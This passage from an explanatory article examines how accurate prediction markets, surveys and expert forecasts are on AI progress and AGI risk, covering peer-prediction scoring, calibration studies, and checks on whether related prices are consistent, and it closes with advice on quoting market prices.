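Honesty is not the only stable pattern, either. Suppose everyone expects the forecast to stay at 10%. A forecaster who believes 30% and reports it loses 0.12 if the reference is still 10% at the end, while one who repeats 10% loses nothing. Srinivasan and colleagues make such conformity less appealing by paying zero for it, but a forecaster who expects others to conform still has no reason to report a different belief.

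### What happened when people tried it

Experiments on these methods have produced mixed results. Lehmann reviews more than 25 such experiments and finds sparse, weak evidence that the methods work, mainly because most are too complicated for participants to understand.

The most encouraging test was of reciprocal scoring, in which members of a group earn more when their median forecast is close to another group's. Ezra Karger, who also worked on the self-resolving market, and his colleagues gave ten forecasting tasks to 1,284 people recruited online. Some were not rewarded for accuracy, some were scored on the real outcome, and some earned more by predicting the answers of "superforecasters", people with outstanding forecasting records. Those predicting the superforecasters' answers were significantly more accurate than those with no reward, and almost as accurate as those scored on the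 outcome.

However, the superforecasters were a separate team whose scores depended on what really happened, so participants had good reason to treat their answers as close to the truth. On a question that nobody will settle for decades, the reference group would have no outcome to be scored against, and it might be no better informed than the people trying to predict its answers.

In a 2014 experiment by Xi Alice Gao and colleagues, players in a simple online game each received a private signal and had to report it, and a peer-prediction rule set their pay. Over repeated rounds they learned to coordinate on false reports that paid better. Players who received a fixed fee were more truthful. Cheating was unusually easy because the same people played many rounds and could see what each combination of reports would pay. Honest reporting also took no effort in the game, whereas an honest forecast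 about AI takes work that a fixed fee does not encourage.

A third method, the Bayesian Truth Serum, asks people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer. It then gives higher scores to answers that prove more common than the group predicted. Most experiments have assured participants that honesty would earn them the most, without explaining the scoring. Lehmann concludes that this assurance makes people more truthful regardless of the formula used. However, the assurance is not always true, and people who discover this may stop believing it.

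Some designers still want to use these methods for distant questions about AI. *Save 2050* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) proposes a worldwide forecasting system that would score predictions about the middle of the century by comparing them with other forecasts and with later market prices. The system would label these scores provisional and keep them separate from scores based on facts. A forecaster could then earn something in 2030 for a prediction about 2050, and readers would know from the label that nobody had yet checked the prediction against the outcome.

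## How accurate the prices are

Nobody can yet check most long-range AI prices against an outcome. The best evidence on accuracy comes from questions that resolve quickly and clearly, such as elections and football games, and how far that evidence applies to AI is uncertain.

Dickerson and colleagues (2026) examined about a million settled questions from Polymarket, Kalshi, Manifold and Metaculus, open for anywhere from hours to years. Tabarrok (2026) reports in *Prediction Markets Are Accurate* that events with a forecast of p% happened about p% of the time, although forecasts were consistently too high or too low in some "highly consequential areas".

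A well-calibrated market can also be uninformative. Decker (2026), in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?*, imagines a market that gives every sports team a 50% chance of winning. Half of all teams win, so the market is perfectly calibrated, but its prices don't help predict which teams will win. The Brier score separates such forecasts from more informative ones. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with YES as 1 and NO as 0, so lower is better. Always forecasting 50% scores 0.25, while forecasting 90% for events that happen nine times in ten scores 0.09.

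### Prices a month or more before settlement

Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, studied 353 million trades in 429,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, up to the end of 2025. Le grouped the trades by subject and by time left, then fitted a curve relating price to how often contracts settled YES:

logit(frequency of YES) = a + b × logit(price)

Here logit(x) is ln(x / (1 − x)), and a picks up any general lean towards YES or NO. If a is 0 and b is 1, the market is calibrated. If b is above 1, prices are too close to 50%. On Kalshi, the average b was 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 more than a month before the close. For politics it was 1.73 at that distance. Leaving a aside, those slopes imply the following:

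| Price more than a month ahead | Implied chance, average slope | Implied chance, politics |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5% | 2% |
| 30% | 25% | 19% |
| 70% | 75% | 81% |
| 90% | 95% | 98% |

The last column is not a reliable guide to AI prices. None of the study's six subjects is AI, and prices on entertainment contracts were not squeezed towards 50%. Le's longest time category also groups five weeks with several years.

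Near-certain Polymarket prices tend to be lower when settlement is further off. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (Gebele and Matthes, 2026) estimates that the wait for a payout explains roughly 48–88% of this tendency, so some of it is not a forecasting error. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) finds that Polymarket purchases below ten cents lost money when pooled, but the data were consistent with either a loss or a gain when each market counted equally. A few heavily traded markets may therefore account for much of the usual finding that long shots are overpriced.

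### AI markets that have settled

Manifold has settled thousands of AI markets, mostly on simpler, nearer-term questions than P(doom) after AGI. The forum post *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?* compares their prices with a crude forecast that gives every market its topic's base rate, the share of that topic's markets that settled YES. A score of 0 means the prices' Brier score was no lower than the crude forecast's, and a score of 1 means the prices were perfect.

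| Topic | Markets | 3 days after opening | Halfway | 3 days before settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 4,215 | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| AI timelines | 962 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.63 |
| AI safety | 464 | 0.11 | 0.28 | 0.66 |
| OpenAI | 1,314 | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Sport | 3,412 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.52 |

AI markets were no less accurate than sports markets, but their early prices removed only about a sixth of the error. Across all topics, the early price of a market that took a year or more to settle added almost no information to the base rate. Prices were also too high on average, by about 8 percentage points early on, 6 halfway through and 1 near the end. Much of this bias may come from 6,082 markets on New Year's resolutions, only 16% of which settled YES, so it is not a reason to subtract 8 points from the price of a market on AGI.

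These figures are rough. A commenter pointed out that the post selected markets using facts nobody had at the time, such as how many people eventually traded. The halfway point also couldn't be known in advance, because a market due to close in 2100 might settle in 2028. The writer accepted the criticism and decided to withdraw the post while looking for a better method.

A track record based on settled markets can also be misleading when the markets form a series of deadlines. If AGI arrives in 2030, every market with an earlier deadline will have settled NO, and someone who priced them all at 1% will have an excellent record until then.

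Leo Gao's market on researchers' P(doom) provides one comparison between price and outcome under percentage settlement. In April 2025, its price was just over one percentage point above the survey mean that Gao later chose to count.

### Play money and real money

Most long-range AI markets use play money, so it matters whether traders forecast worse when they risk no real money. Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004) compared prices from the autumn of 2003 for 208 American football games on TradeSports, which used real money, and NewsFutures, which used play money. They took the last price before noon on the day of each game. The favourite won 65.9% of the time on TradeSports and 66.8% on NewsFutures, and the average forecast errors were 0.439 and 0.436. They suggested that real money may encourage more research, but that people on a play-money site can build up a large balance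 only by forecasting well, so good forecasters gain influence.

Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, reaches a similar conclusion from 1,141 markets over 12 years on Hypermind, a play-money site with small cash prizes. Halfway through a market, Hypermind's Brier score was 0.119, compared with 0.155 for Polymarket and 0.151 for Kalshi, both adjusted to Hypermind's mix of topics. But the sites' markets covered different questions, and Servan-Schreiber concludes only that the sites are about equally accurate. Hypermind published the report, and Servan-Schreiber was at NewsFutures during the football study.

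Manifold is less accurate. In *Calibration City*, the programmer wasabipesto matched 931 markets on the same questions across several sites. A month before closing, 62% of markets were within 30 percentage points of the correct answer. Overall, Kalshi led by a few percent, Metaculus was best on science, and Manifold ranked low enough that its co-founder Austin Chen said he was "slightly peeved". Hypermind gives traders one starting balance and no refills, so poor forecasters lose their influence. Its results are therefore weak evidence about play-money sites that are run differently.

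In 2025 a student called brod planned a stricter test on Manifold, using at least 150 pairs of Manifold and Polymarket markets with identical rules. Even that test would probably use prices from one week before settlement, when the cost of waiting for a payout and the vagueness of distant prospects matter least.

### What elections and sport leave out

Markets with more trading are not reliably more accurate. *Price as Focal Point* (2026) reports a study by Clinton and Huang of more than 2,500 markets on the 2024 US elections. PredictIt, which had long capped positions at $850, got 93% of its markets right, compared with 78% for Kalshi and 67% for Polymarket, both of which had far more trading. The sites did not all list the same questions, so the gap may partly reflect how hard each site's questions were.

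Very thin trading seems to make prices less accurate. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* found that markets beat every poll-based model in the presidential race. The markets that did poorly were those on individual House districts, which Kalshi ran for only six days and which attracted little trading. Long-range AI markets run much longer, but they often have even fewer traders.

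A market on P(doom) after AGI also lacks an election's fixed date, official result, regular polls, decades of precedent and frequent chances for traders to learn from mistakes. The conditional form may further reduce accuracy. Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, but that researchers still need to find out how far this skill declines on conditional and other unusual ones.

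### How surveys and experts did on AI

Surveys and personal forecasts cover AI in more detail than market prices do, although respondents cannot trade against one another. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it.

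| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Length of software task AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
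| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 researchers) | Hundreds of important open problems solved by October 2026 |

Todd's forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may prove too high. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. People underestimated what AI could do but not how fast the economy would change, which matters for markets that define AGI by its economic effects.

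The errors were smaller over a single year. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, a test of simple computer tasks, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest error was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low.

The fact that AI beat these forecasts doesn't establish that AGI markets are also too pessimistic, because settlement dates depend on more than AI's abilities. Metaculus' dates for its two AGI questions moved later over the same period, probably in part because forecasters weren't sure anyone would run the required tests. A forecaster can underestimate how fast AI will improve and still be right that a market that requires AI to assemble a model Ferrari will settle late.

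### The 2026 review of AGI forecasting

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed surveys, markets and other methods for the research organisation RAND in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Language models drafted most of the text under human direction and checking. The review makes several criticisms of prediction markets:

- Traders' money is tied up until a question settles.
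- People who hold stakes in AI companies may want to move a price in order to influence what others believe about AGI.
- A rich trader can do this most easily in a thin market.
- The people who trade may share a technologist's outlook that a more representative group would not.

People plausibly have an incentive to distort prices, and Rasooly and Rozzi's experiment on Manifold showed that the effects of small pushes on prices can last for weeks. The review does not measure how often anyone has distorted prices in an AGI market.

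It also argues that markets probably give earlier dates than surveys do, because markets need narrow, checkable targets, which are easier to reach. This is only partly right, since a narrow target such as the model Ferrari can also be reached late.

The review's main point is that forecasters who are well calibrated on next year's test scores may still be poorly calibrated on human-level AI. No one has a track record on AGI, because it has happened at most once. In an analysis of 95 older predictions about AI, experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from predictions that had already failed.

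For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, for eight weeks in 2023. By the end, the worried group's median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%. The participants looked for questions due by 2030 whose answers would change their minds. They expected one of the best to close only about 5% of the gap, or roughly one percentage point. Even an excellent record on near-term AI questions would therefore do little to help either group decide whose long-range estimate to believe.

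### Can related prices all be right?

The coherence test checks whether any single set of probabilities could produce all the prices at once, and it can be applied before the outcome is known. If "AGI before 2030" is priced higher than "AGI before 2035" under the same definition, no such set exists and at least one price is wrong. Prices that pass the test can still all be wrong.

Suppose Manifold gives a 65% chance of ASI before 2031 and a 28% chance that US life expectancy will be at least 100 in 2050. Assume that only ASI arriving before 2031 could raise life expectancy so far. Assume too that such an ASI has a 25% chance of killing everyone by 2050, which is a guess and not a market price. The prices then imply four futures:

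| Future | Calculation | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| ASI, and life expectancy of at least 100 | given by the price | 28% |
| ASI, and everyone dead by 2050 | 0.65 × 0.25 | 16% |
| ASI, people survive, life expectancy below 100 | 0.65 − 0.28 − 0.16 | 21% |
| No ASI before 2031 | 1 − 0.65 | 35% |

These prices pass. They would fail only if the life-expectancy price were above 49%, the chance of getting ASI and surviving it. The third row is still surprising, because it gives a one-in-five chance that people live alongside superintelligence for 19 years or more without living much longer. (Among futures with ASI the figure is 32%, which is easy to misquote as the overall chance.)

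Different definitions could explain part of it. A market may count a system as ASI if it surpasses people in "virtually all domains of interest", even if it has not transformed medicine. Official life expectancy depends on a whole country's death rates in a given year, so deaths from accidents and among people without access to treatment hold it down. A cure for ageing in 2045 might not raise life expectancy to 100 by 2050.

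Other corrections make the puzzle worse. If 8 of the 28 points come from ASI that arrives after 2031, the third row rises to 29%. Traders also have no use for winnings if everyone is dead, so the 28% may be conditional on people surviving. The overall chance would then be about 23%, and the third row would be 25%. The simplest explanation may be that few people have worked hard on a price for 2050.

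Combining prices from different dates can create a contradiction where there was none. RemNi's market on ASI before 2031 was at 33% in April 2025. If that figure replaces the 65%, the chance of ASI without extinction falls to 25%, below the 28% for long lives.

### Before quoting a price

The number of traders is the first thing to check, because a price may reflect the views of only a small group. The total amount traded also matters. In the Manifold data on settled markets, most of the improvement in accuracy came from the first 1,000 mana of trading, and markets with less than a few hundred mana traded were barely more accurate than the base rate.

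A market's liquidity can differ from the total traded in it. A reader can test liquidity by entering a bet of M50, without placing it, and seeing how far the displayed price would move. If it would move by ten points, one person could have set the current price with a small bet.

A market's rules show whether it can be voided and who decides. If it can, anyone quoting the price should use "if" to state the condition, and readers should ask whether the market is more likely to be voided under one answer than the other. The quotation should also include the rules' definition of AGI or doom, because the market's title may suggest something broader. For a market that settles to a percentage, the quotation should describe the price as the expected answer rather than a probability.

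A quoted price should include its date, and preferably the date of the last substantial trade, since the price shown today may come from a trade made a year ago. For Manifold's ladder on researchers' median P(doom) after AGI, a fair quotation would be: "In April 2026, 17 traders on the play-money site Manifold put the chance at 69% that AI researchers' median P(doom) will be above 10% once AI is better at AI research than the average researcher."
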